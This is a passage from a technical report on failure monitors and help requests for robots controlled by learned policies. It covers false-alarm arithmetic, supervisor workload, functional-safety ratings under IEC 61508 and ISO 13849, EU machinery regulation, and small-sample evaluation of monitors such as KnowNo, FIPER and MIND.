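After the first instruction, two options remain and the robot asks which mug to load. After the second, only one remains and the robot loads it. If the owner gave the first instruction but meant the orange mug, the right option is not among the two. This is one of the errors that the 15% allows for.

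Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios, which took about 1.5 hours to label for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones. They tested KnowNo on a UR5 arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability reaches a set level.

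| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Tasks with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, 75% target | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% target | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer requests for help than the simpler rule, but it still asked for help in most tasks. The researchers deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary household might ask less often.

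The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. In the kitchen, individual actions worked about 86% of the time, which explains most of the gap between 87% and 76%. The guarantee also assumes that the written description includes everything relevant and that new scenarios resemble the calibration ones.

The person must also answer correctly. If a tired owner always picks the option the model ranks highest, the robot does what it would have done without asking. In the kitchen test, that gave the right plan only 62% of the time. Some ambiguous requests also don't lead to a question. When the robot was told to put a soda in "the drawer" and there were two, KnowNo kept only the top one, which happened to be right.

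*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extended the method to teams of robots. Fifteen robots with 28 possible actions each have about 5 × 10²¹ combinations of actions, too many to score. The robots therefore choose in turn, and each considers the choices already made. If a robot is left with several options, the team can choose again in a different order before the robot asks a person for help.

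In 110 simulated household missions with GPT-3.5 and no reordering, robot teams with a 90% target had the right plan 95% of the time and asked for help with 4.4% of decisions. With a 95% target, they had the right plan 97% of the time and asked about 8.1% of decisions. With a weaker model, Llama 2-7b, they asked about 25% and 40% of decisions at the same targets. Three robots that take ten steps each make 30 decisions, so even a 4.4% rate means more than one question per mission on average. The guarantee again assumes that the answers are correct and that the robots carry out the plan without errors.

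### One true alarm in twenty

With KnowNo, the robot asks for help before it acts, while most monitors raise alarms during the task. Suppose the kitchen robot does 200 tasks a day and fails at 2% of them. Its monitor catches 91% of failures and raises false alarms on 35% of successes, which were FIPER's rates with its simple threshold.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task fails | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
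| Task succeeds | 68.6 | 127.4 | 196 |

The monitor raises about 72 alarms a day, and only one in 20 is true. In a laboratory test where half the attempts fail, 72% of the same monitor's alarms would be true, because there are many more failures to detect.

If *p* is the failure rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, most alarms are true only if

*f < pd / (1 − p)*

For the kitchen robot, the limit on the false-alarm rate is 0.02 × 0.91 / 0.98, or about 1.9%, but the monitor's rate is 35%. For nine in ten alarms to be true, the rate would have to be about 0.2%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also lowers the detection rate. FIPER's strictest setting caught 59% of failures and raised false alarms in 13% of successes. At those rates, the kitchen robot would raise 2.4 true alarms and 25 false ones a day.

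When a policy fails less often, a larger share of its monitor's alarms are false. *KinetIQ Ascend*, a blog post from the robot maker Humanoid, sets a target of 99.9% success for industrial work. With one failure in 1,000 tasks, the first monitor would raise about 385 alarms for every true one, and its false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.09% for most alarms to be true. A conformal threshold needs at least about 1,100 successful calibration rollouts to guarantee a rate that low.

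FIPER's rates include altered scenes, so the false-alarm rate in a familiar kitchen may be lower. But even a 5% rate, a common target in studies, would mean about ten false alarms a day, compared with fewer than four true ones.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Whether 69 false alarms are too many depends on what they prevent. Let *M* be the cost of a missed failure and *I* the cost of an interruption. If a monitor could estimate the probability *q* that the current attempt will fail, the robot should stop when the expected loss exceeds the cost of stopping:

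*q > I / M*

If an interruption costs $1 of someone's time and a missed failure costs $30 in broken crockery, the robot should stop whenever the chance of failure is above 3.3%. Most of its stops can therefore be false alarms even when the threshold is sensible.

Most monitors give a score instead of a probability. The same rule then says to stop when the ratio of how often that score occurs in failures to how often it occurs in successes is greater than

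*(1 − p)/p × I/(M − I)*

To justify an alarm, a score has to be 1.7 times as common among failures as among successes when the failure rate is 2%, and 34 times as common when the rate is 0.1%. The maker should therefore raise the alarm threshold as the policy improves, even if the costs stay the same.

If the maker can choose only between a few tested settings, it can compare their daily costs by multiplying missed failures by *M* and alarms by *I*, then adding the two. The table shows the results for the three FIPER settings that require both signals, with *I* at $1.

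| Setting | Missed failures a day | Alarms a day | Cost if *M* is $10 | Cost if *M* is $30 | Cost if *M* is $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 4 | 0 | $40 | $120 | $400 |
| Simple threshold | 0.4 | 72 | $76 | $83 | $108 |
| Conformal band | 1.1 | 34 | $45 | $68 | $146 |
| Conformal constant | 1.6 | 28 | $44 | $77 | $192 |

For cheap mugs, the owner is better off without any of these monitors. The conformal band is cheapest when a failure costs $30, and the setting with the most false alarms is cheapest when a failure costs $100. The calculation assumes that every true alarm comes early enough to prevent the whole loss. It also works only for losses that someone can reasonably price, so it is unsuitable for deciding how well to protect people from the arm.

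### When robots queue for a supervisor

The cost of an interruption also depends on how many robots share a supervisor. Suppose each robot works for an average of 10 minutes between alarms, which is about right for 72 alarms in a 12-hour day, and the supervisor needs an average of 2 minutes to deal with each one. If both times vary randomly, a standard queueing model gives these averages:

| Robots | Wait before help starts | Share of time each robot works |
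|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 83% |
| 5 | 2.0 minutes | 72% |
| 10 | 8.4 minutes | 49% |

With ten robots, the supervisor is busy 98% of the time and the robots stand idle half the time. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1.9% with the same detection rate, each robot would work for about 99 minutes between alarms, and the average wait would be 25 seconds. The maker must make sure a robot can wait safely, since a pose that is safe for a few seconds may not be safe for eight minutes.

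The supervisor's time limits how often robots can request help. If a supervisor can handle 100 requests a day from ten robots, each robot can make ten. If each robot does 200 tasks a day, the maker sets the threshold so that it requests help in about 5% of them. ThriftyDAgger similarly adjusts its thresholds to meet a target intervention rate. This limits the supervisor's workload but not the number of missed failures, so the maker has to check both.

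The system also has to decide which robot gets help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives priority to robots that are stuck, then to those whose policy is uncertain, then to those at risk of getting stuck. The paper measures the return on human effort, defined as the fleet's successes relative to the time people spend helping.

In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, this ranking gave up to 8.8 times the return of other methods. The simulated supervisors were programs that could switch between robots instantly. With four real arms pushing cubes and two people helping, its lead was small. Hoque and colleagues suggest this is partly because people choose freely between equally good pushes, so the policy can be uncertain even when it needs no help.

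### Does the workload fall as the robot learns?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a system called Sirius-Fleet in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*. It learns from human interventions and checks whether the futures it predicts are novel or likely to end in failure, as the group's earlier monitor did, but it covers many tasks at once. After each round of work, the system retrains the policy on the new data and relaxes the novelty threshold for tasks in which people rarely intervene.

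On ten tasks with a real Franka arm, the policy's success rate without help rose by 45% over three rounds. With help, the system succeeded more than 95% of the time, and the monitor requested help less often as the policy improved. However, only five operators took part, and people had to watch all 600 attempts in the first round because the monitor had no interventions to learn from.

The study gives human effort only as part of a combined score, which an earlier study by Liu and colleagues defines for a single robot as

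*success rate / (1 + H/T)*

*H* counts human interventions and *T* counts all time steps. This score changes little with the supervisor's workload. A system that always succeeds scores 0.91 if *H/T* is 10% and 0.95 if it is 5%, so halving the workload improves the score by only about 5%. To plan shifts, a manager needs the number of requests per hour and the minutes each one takes.

In the earlier study, some of ThriftyDAgger's false alarms came from its disagreement score, which rose when the gripper was about to grasp or release something because the demonstrations varied at these moments. Its risk estimate also changed as the task progressed, so a fixed threshold caused false alarms at the beginning and missed failures at the end. Liu and colleagues reduced false alarms by requesting help only if several recent moments looked like failures. Even so, of the steps flagged by either their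 monitor or a human observer on the two real tasks, only 21% and 26% were flagged by both. Each task had one human observer, so another might have flagged different steps.

### Intervention rates from working robots

Most of the evidence from robots in regular use comes from the companies that make or run them. Fortune (2026) reports that Nomagic, a maker of warehouse robots, used a VLA for the situations where its robots most often got stuck. The company says this roughly halved the rate of interventions caused by the robots in live operation. A relative figure doesn't show how many calls a supervisor still has to answer.

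Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* is a robot maker's account of humanoid robots that loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in over 1,250 hours. Figure aimed for no interventions per shift but doesn't give the actual number. It also aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles. At the average pace, a ten-hour shift has about 240 cycles, so a robot that just met this goal would misload parts in two or three of them.

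*Habilis-β* (2026) proposes reporting both tasks per hour and the mean time between interventions, measured while the robot runs continuously. This is more useful than reporting the time between interventions alone, because a robot could go longer without help by working more slowly.

Waymo (2026) reports that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 self-driving cars, or one agent for about every 43 cars. The cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, so even if the agents were never idle, they could give each ride no more than about 1.8 minutes of attention on average. The figures don't show how often the cars request help, and they may not apply to a robot arm holding a plate, which can't pull over as a car can.

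US Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven operators of self-driving vehicles how often people intervene, among other questions. In its March report, the office accused the companies of a "stunning lack of transparency" about remote assistance.

Intervention figures also depend on what each company counts. In a letter, Senator Markey's office contrasts an anonymous former Waymo operator, who reportedly intervened about 30 times a day, with the company's public figure of 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles in 2020, and calls the reason for the gap unclear. The two figures may count different events. In its reply, which the senator's office published, the truck company Aurora says its remote specialists can advise a vehicle but can't drive it. Companies might differ on whether such advice counts as an intervention.

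### When supervisors stop responding

If only one alarm in 20 is true, a supervisor who dismisses every alarm without looking is right 95% of the time. Hospital staff and plant operators call this problem alarm fatigue. The studies of robot monitors above did not measure it, and KnowNo's guarantee assumes it does not occur.

A supervisor who checks a random half of the 72 daily alarms from FIPER's simple threshold would catch 1.8 failures a day. A supervisor who checks all 28 alarms from the strictest setting would catch 2.4. The strictest setting would therefore prevent more failures in practice, even though its detection rate in the laboratory was lower.

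The maker can reduce this risk by saving requests for cases where a person can help. The robot could also combine repeated alarms with the same cause, so that a new set of orange mugs leads to one request instead of one per mug. If supervisors can silence one kind of alarm for a limited time, they have less reason to switch off the whole monitor. The maker should record what share of alarms supervisors dismiss, because a rise may be the first sign that they have stopped checking.

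### Are frequent stops acceptable early on?

Some developers would accept many interruptions at first because each one can produce training data. A supervisor who takes over when a robot misses a mug also demonstrates how to recover, and one correction can improve every robot in the fleet. Sirius-Fleet's improvement supports this view. Hoque and colleagues go further and initially leave stuck robots idle so that supervisors can spend their time demonstrating good actions to the other robots.

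This argument works best while the policy still fails often. If the policy fails in 40% of 200 daily tasks, the same monitor raises about 73 true alarms and 42 false ones, so most interruptions lead to a useful correction. At a 2% failure rate, the supervisor handles 69 false alarms and makes fewer than four corrections. A false alarm may still show that the robot can handle an orange mug, but the robot could have recorded that success without stopping.

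A warehouse can pay trained supervisors to correct robots during a trial. In a home, the owner would put up with the interruptions while the maker gets most of the benefit, and the owner might learn to ignore alarms before they become reliable. It makes more sense to collect corrections from paid staff, and to release the robot to homes only once its requests for help are rare enough for an owner to take each one seriously.

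## Using a monitor as a safety function under machinery standards

A safety function is one whose failure would increase risk, so the maker must show its reliability under a safety standard. A laser scanner that stops the arm when a person comes close performs a safety function, but a monitor that asks the owner about an orange mug does not, because nobody is in more danger if it fails. The maker needs much stronger evidence that a monitor works if it is all that keeps the arm from hitting someone than if it only warns the owner that a mug is slipping and may break.

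### How the standards rate a safety function

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, gives a safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. ISO 13849, which covers machine control systems, uses performance levels from a to e. Both scales limit how often the function may fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves people unprotected. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the levels correspond roughly as follows.

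| Dangerous failures per million hours | Performance level | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | a | None |
| 3 to 10 | b | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | c | 1 |
| 0.1 to 1 | d | 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | e | 3 |

The performance level also depends on the structure of the system and on its diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that its self-tests detect:

*DC = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures*

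Suppose the parts of a scanner fail dangerously 2.5 times per million hours, and self-tests detect 90% of these failures and stop the arm. That leaves about 0.25 undetected dangerous failures per million hours, which is within the limit for level d. The 90% is the diagnostic coverage, which concerns only faults in the safety system's own parts, so catching 91% of failed tasks does not give a monitor a diagnostic coverage of 91%.

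For a rating, both standards require a low failure rate and measures against systematic faults, which are mistakes in a specification, design or program. Unlike a broken wire, which affects one robot, a programming mistake causes the same failure in every robot that runs the program whenever the same conditions occur. Data on component lifetimes can't predict such mistakes, so the standards rely on a controlled process in which engineers write precise requirements, review the design, test it against the requirements and manage every change.

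ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, uses these ratings. Its 2011 edition required performance level d by default, with a structure in which no single fault disables the safety function. The 2025 edition states the requirements for individual safety functions more explicitly and divides robots into two classes, with lighter requirements for small, slow robots that can exert little force. The standard doesn't cover household robots, but level d is still a useful reference point for the kitchen robot.

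### Three million hours without a failure

Level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If failures occur at random with a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e^(−λT)*. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below the limit, the maker needs a failure-free test so long that a robot exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing it:

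*T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 million hours*

Running for the required 3 million hours or so without a failure would take one robot 342 years of day and night operation, or a fleet of 1,000 robots about four months. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

Makers of ordinary safety devices avoid such tests by calculating the rate from failure data for relays, sensors and circuits, which works because hardware breaks down at roughly predictable rates. But a learned detector that confuses a hand with a plate can miss the hand every time, even when the camera and processor work perfectly. Hardware that meets level d can therefore run a detector that misses most hazards.

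*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) separates these errors from hardware and software faults for the same reason. It uses ideas from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when a system works as built but doesn't perform well enough.

The number of hazards a monitor has faced is more informative than the number of hours it has run, because hours without a hazard don't test whether it would detect one. If someone reaches into the arm's path once an hour, keeping missed hazards below one per million hours means missing fewer than one reach in a million. Showing that takes about three million trials without a miss. If someone reaches in only once every 1,000 hours, the limit is one miss in 1,000, and about 3,000 trials without a miss are enough. At five minutes each, these would take 250 hours.

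This conversion shows how far current monitors are from the target, though it isn't enough by itself to establish a rating. With its simple threshold, FIPER detected 91% of failed tasks. Even in the case of the rare reaches, a monitor that detected 91% of hazards would miss about 90 per million hours, which is 90 times the limit.

### Can a learned monitor have a safety rating?

The argument that it can't, at least for now, runs as follows:

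1. A rated safety function needs evidence against systematic faults as well as random hardware failures.
2. When a learned monitor misses a hazard, the cause is usually systematic, because the same input would produce the same miss on any robot with that software.
3. The standards control systematic faults by having engineers specify the right behaviour and check the design against it, which nobody can fully do for a learned monitor.
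4. Test results can't yet make up for this.
5. A learned monitor therefore can't now be a rated safety function.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) gives reasons to accept the point about specification. Engineers can't list the correct output for every input, trace a wrong output to its cause or inspect the network's logic as they would a program's. They also have to validate the whole system again after any retraining. The paper cites a table in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 that advises against artificial intelligence, but that advice concerns its use for correcting faults, so it isn't a general ban on learned detectors.

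A maker could respond by restricting the claim from "detects unfamiliar situations", which has no clear test, to "detects a lens too foggy to show the lines on a printed chart". An engineer can specify the chart, the light and the response time, then test many levels of fog. Burton expects many applications to need such restrictions, either on the situations covered or on how often the system must be available. Restricting the claim helps, but only with hazards that someone has already identified. For a claim that narrow, a simple measurement of image sharpness may also be enough and be easier to certify.

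Redundancy is another possible reply. Suppose three monitors each miss 5% of hazards, and any one of them can stop the robot. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.0125% of hazards. But if all three miss the same 1% of hazards, perhaps because every training set lacked steam, the combined miss rate is at least 1%, 80 times as high. Morikawa and Matsubara therefore call for three or more components that differ in their inputs, or in their models, training data and development teams. Even then, they think each component may need measures against systematic faults at the original safety level. In the aircraft-landing study by Dario and colleagues, three quite different monitors together caught slightly fewer errors than independent ones would have.

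Quantitative tests could in principle replace some of the missing design evidence. The difficulty is that the result depends on which situations the maker tests. Burton describes the requirement as a contract: whenever certain assumptions about the surroundings hold, the system must meet certain guarantees. The condition for acceptable safety is

*P(guarantees met | assumptions hold) ≥ acceptance level*

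The probability refers to the situations the robot will meet in use, and nobody knows their exact mix. Suppose a monitor misses 0.1% of hazards in clear air and 20% in steam. If steam is present in 1% of the tests, the measured miss rate is about 0.3%. In a kitchen with steam 10% of the time, the miss rate is about 2.1%, seven times as high. More tests with the same mix would reduce the random error in the measured rate but would not correct this difference.

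*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022), an older study of image classifiers, also shows how much the rate of false alarms depends on the test. Three detectors were set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images. With everyday photographs as the unfamiliar images, the detectors also rejected between 46% and 72% of familiar images. With random noise, they rejected from 0.5% of familiar images on one network to 99.8% on another. Newer detectors may do better, but a 95% target still allows one miss in 20, whereas even the case with rare reaches requires fewer than one in 1,000.

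Years of safe operation might also help justify using a monitor as a safety function. Morikawa and Matsubara list this "proven in use" route among their five options. But the hours count only if the software and conditions stay the same and someone would have noticed a failure. A monitor can miss a hand many times without anyone being hurt, so its failures might go unnoticed, and a maker who retrains the monitor every month would have to restart the count each time.

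The broadest reply is an assurance case, also called a safety case, a structured argument with documented evidence for each claim. For the foggy lens, the maker might have to support four claims:

- The written limit on fog is strict enough that the policy still moves safely up to that limit.
- The monitor detects fog beyond the limit quickly and reliably enough.
- The robot's response to the alarm is safe.
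- The first three claims stay true as the robot ages and its software changes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes how to build a safety case. Developers work out how each learned component could contribute to a hazard and set its requirements accordingly. Independent testers check the component on data the developers did not use for training. After release, the robot records any violations, and the maker needs a plan for responding to alerts.

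In Burton's terms, an out-of-distribution detector can help check whether the assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that the system meets its guarantees when they do. The robot can drop the white mug in ordinary conditions, so the assurance case needs separate evidence about such failures.

An assurance case shows weak points but doesn't supply missing evidence. The argument against a rating is therefore convincing for a general novelty detector or failure predictor, whose target nobody can fully specify. The argument is weaker for a narrow detector with a defined target, stable software and thousands of realistic trials.

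If a supplier offers a learned monitor with a safety certificate, the maker should check what the certificate covers. It might cover the processor and the stop circuit but not how often the network misses a hazard. A useful certificate would name the hazard, the permitted conditions, the software version and the detection performance that the assessor accepted.

### Letting a conventional stop carry the safety claim

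The maker can avoid most of these problems by using a conventional device for protection. A suitably rated laser scanner stops the arm whenever someone comes too close, whatever the policy or the learned monitor does. Morikawa and Matsubara call adding such a safety mechanism one of the most popular measures in functional safety. If the mechanism is sufficiently independent, the maker can treat the learned component as not safety-related. The mechanism then has to meet the safety level originally assigned to that component, so using a learned monitor as the mechanism would raise the same problems again.

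The learned monitor can still make the robot more useful, for example by slowing the arm early so that the scanner triggers fewer hard stops. Whether the monitor needs a safety rating depends on what it is allowed to change.

| What the monitor does | If it misses a hazard | Does it need a rating? |
|---|---|---|
| Slows the arm before the scanner would stop it | The scanner still stops the arm in time | No, if the risk assessment doesn't rely on the slowdown |
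| Lets the arm move faster when the scene looks familiar | The arm may be too fast for the scanner to stop it in time | Yes |
| Stops the arm for people, with no scanner | The arm may hit someone | Yes |

The monitor should therefore be able to add to the rated system's restrictions on the robot but never relax them. It also must not be able to block or delay the scanner's stop signal, for example by overloading a computer that both use.

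This design protects people only from hazards that conventional devices can detect or prevent. A scanner can stop the arm near a person, but it can't detect that a tin is sealed, and stopping may be the wrong response if the robot is holding a hot pan. For these hazards, the maker can look for other measures that don't depend on a learned monitor. The microwave could accept a start command only from a person, and the robot could carry hot pans only in a holder that keeps its grip without power. Each measure rules out some useful work, but that loss is easier to justify than a claim that the monitor will detect every dangerous tin.

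### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements that a maker could claim to meet.

The technical report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to add requirements. Part 1, subtitled "Requirements", became a registered project in May 2024. As proposed, Part 2 would give guidance on much the same uses as the technical report. Part 3 gives examples of application. The comment period on Part 3's committee draft closed in April 2026, so its content could still change. A maker can use the drafts to plan, but shouldn't present compliance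 with them as a safety rating.

### Does a frozen network count as "self-evolving"?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation excludes many household appliances that fall under other EU product laws, so it may not cover the kitchen robot if the maker sells it for home use. It would more clearly cover a version for restaurant kitchens.

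The regulation has one category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and another for machines with such systems built in. Both require an independent assessor, called a notified body. For a machine with a built-in system, the assessor examines only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026).

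The law does not define "self-evolving". A monitor that updates its own threshold after each rollout seems to qualify, but most learned monitors use networks whose weights do not change after release.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that frozen networks fall within the category. It reads the law as applying to behaviour that emerged from learning, whether or not the learning continues. The category's purpose supports this view. One ground for putting a product type in the strictest group is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and a frozen network can be just as hard to assess as one that keeps learning.

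The regulation's wording suggests that not every trained network is "self-evolving". If every one were, the term would add little to "using machine learning approaches". The regulation also requires makers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its lifecycle. The recitals in the signed text, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), describe machines that can learn new actions and become more autonomous. This language fits systems that change after sale better than frozen ones. Intertek's reading is still safer for planning, because a maker who wrongly skips the assessment may have to withdraw the product.

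Whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving makes little practical difference for monitors that detect people. These devices belong to a second group, whose makers can assess their own product only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they need a notified body, as the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported in August 2026 that harmonised standards on AI were not yet available under the regulation, so a learned person detector will probably need outside assessment whether or not it is frozen. The definition matters more for a monitor that detects bad grips or foggy lenses, because such a monitor may not belong to either group if it isn't self-evolving.

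The law also forbids a self-evolving control system from making the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". If this applies to the kitchen robot and its defined task is loading a dishwasher, the robot may not microwave a tin, even if it can do so well. Such a system must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the records must be kept for a year. For control systems in general, the law forbids changes to settings or rules, including during learning, if they could lead to a hazard. A safety monitor that raises its own threshold until it no longer responds to a foggy lens would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

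### The July 2026 amendment

The European Union changed the rules for AI in machinery with an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. AI safety components in machines were due to come under the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, but most of those requirements will no longer apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers can use those developed for the AI Act to show that they meet the Regulation's AI requirements.

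The amendment didn't change the January 2027 start date or the wording on self-evolving behaviour, but it left some guidance outdated. Under the notified bodies' earlier recommendations, assessors of self-evolving systems must be able to check the AI Act's high-risk requirements, most of which no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission is also preparing a guide to the regulation, which was planned for the last quarter of 2026, according to IBF Solutions. The guide will not be binding, so it can't finally settle whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving.

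The amendment also revised the AI Act's definition of a safety component. That definition still helps determine which AI systems in machines the new requirements will cover. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A monitor that slows the arm near people could meet this definition even when the risk assessment relies on a scanner for protection. The maker therefore can't assume that calling the monitor an availability feature will exempt it from the requirements.

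Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise the change in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, warning that AI-specific protections could be missing until August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record that would let the driver find out why. They claim that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, which is fair for matters such as training data, but they overlook the rule on recording safety decisions. That rule still might not help the driver, because it may not apply if the braking network is frozen, and the records exist only so that the maker can answer requests from national authorities.

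## How the methods have been tested on real robots

Researchers have tested many of these monitors on physical robots, but mostly in small laboratory studies where an alarm could not stop the robot. This report has not yet described two of the most recent monitors. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIND, which reads a VLA's internal features. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) introduces a monitor that learns from failures in a computer reconstruction of the robot's surroundings.

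In a replayed test, researchers run the monitor on recordings. In a live test, its alarms can change what the robot does.

| Study | Robot and policy | Tasks and rollouts | What changed | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agia and colleagues (Sentinel) | Mobile robot, single-task policy | 1 task, 20 rollouts | Chair started outside its demonstrated positions | Replayed | Caught 10 of 10 failures, with 1 false alarm in 10 successes |
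| Xu and colleagues (FAIL-Detect) | Two Franka arms, single-task policies | 2 tasks, up to 50 rollouts per setting | Towel moved, crumpled or a new colour | Replayed | Balanced accuracy 0.74 |
| Römer and colleagues (FIPER) | Franka arm and mobile robot, single-task policies | 2 tasks, 40 rollouts | Rope turned, chair moved | Replayed | Balanced accuracy 0.85 and 0.96 |
| *SAFE* | Franka arm, π0-FAST | 13 tasks, 780 rollouts including training | Tasks withheld from the predictor | Replayed | AUROC 0.64 on withheld tasks |
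| Jadhav and colleagues | SO-101 arms, four VLAs | 434 rollouts | New task or policy version | Replayed | AUROC 0.66 after the change |
| Zhou and colleagues (PATCH) | Robot arms, policy with action chunks | 20 live rollouts | Obstructions in the robot's path | Live | Robot completed 17 of 20 tasks |
| Liu and colleagues (ReAP) | Two PIPER arms, π0.5 | 3 tasks, 120 rollouts | No staged change reported | Alarms recorded live but not acted on | Balanced accuracy 0.80 |
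| Ahmed and colleagues (MIND) | Franka arm with a robotic hand, π0.5 | 2 tasks, 41 rollouts | No staged change reported | Replayed | AUROC 0.84 and 0.70 for the best versions |
| Ahmed and Begum (TAIL-Safe) | Franka arm, single-task policy | 2 tasks, 200 rollouts | Objects moved up to 5 cm or turned up to 30° | Live, with automatic corrections | Success rose from 20–25% to 100% |

The monitors can't be ranked from these results because the tests used different measures and tasks. KnowNo also ran live, since its robots waited for a person's answer.

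### What small samples allow

Suppose a monitor catches 22 of 25 failures, or 88%. (ContactGuard's result for cups would be exactly this if half of its 50 attempts failed.) A confidence interval gives the range of true detection rates that fit such a result reasonably well. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is

*[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of failures and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the monitor caught 22 of 25 failures, the interval runs from 70% to 96%, so it might miss as many as 30% of failures or as few as 4%.

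The same formula gives these intervals for some of the hardware results:

| Result | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel: 10 of 10 failures caught | 100% | 72–100% |
| Sentinel: false alarms in 1 of 10 successes | 10% | 2–40% |
| PATCH: 17 of 20 tasks completed | 85% | 64–95% |
| Monitor modelled on FIPER, in the same test: 6 of 20 | 30% | 15–52% |
| TAIL-Safe: 50 of 50 tasks completed | 100% | 93–100% |

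The samples are small, but the intervals for PATCH and the method it was compared with don't overlap, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. Sentinel detected every failure in its tests, but in a sample this small, its true miss rate could still be a quarter.

The formula assumes that the rollouts are independent, which is often doubtful. If failures come in groups of *m* similar cases, and ρ is the correlation within a group, *n* failures carry about as much information as

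*n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

independent ones. With five groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, 25 failures count as about 11, and the interval for 88% widens to 59–97%. MIND's cup task is an extreme case, because all 14 failures came from one arrangement of the objects.

Running more rollouts doesn't help much if the policy rarely fails. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* recorded 500 simulated rollouts on familiar tasks, only 14 of which failed. After correcting for rollout length, the paper could not distinguish any of its detectors from chance. It rightly treats this as a lack of data, not as evidence that the detectors don't work.

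### MIND: an alarm with an explanation

A single number inside a VLA usually mixes information about several things, such as the gripper's position and its next movement. MIND separates them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a longer list in which almost every entry is zero. If *x* is the original vector, *x̂* is the version rebuilt from the list and *αᵢ* is the strength of entry *i*, training minimises

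*‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ*

The first term keeps the list accurate and the second keeps most entries at zero. For the vision-language part of π0.5, the list had 8,192 entries, and typically only 30 to 40 were active at once.

Ahmed and colleagues then match entries to concepts from a fixed list, such as "the gripper closes next". An entry keeps its name only if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the entry is active, including in recordings not used to choose the name. The monitor computes a score from how long the named entries stay active and how often they switch on and off, and raises an alarm when the score stays high for three frames. If "the gripper closes next" is active but "the gripper is near the bowl" is not, the alarm can show that the policy is about to close the gripper too early.

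The real robot arm had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, or stack two cups inside a third. It failed 11 of 19 attempts at the first task and 14 of 22 at the second. Because there were so few attempts, the researchers scored each one using a monitor trained on all the others. The table gives the AUROC with its 95% interval.

| Monitor | Pot and lid | Cups |
|---|---|---|
| MIND, main version | 0.70 (0.44–0.95) | 0.60 (0.33–0.86) |
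| Monitor using all the layer's numbers, without names | 0.74 (0.45–0.93) | 0.61 (0.32–0.85) |
| MIND, best of several versions | 0.84 (0.64–1.00) | 0.70 (0.49–0.90) |

Only the 0.84 result has an interval that excludes chance, and it comes from just 11 failures and 8 successes. The main version did no better than the monitor without names. The best version for the pot and lid caught 8 of the 11 failures, with one false alarm. The best version for the cups caught none of the four failures on the first cup and all six on the second.

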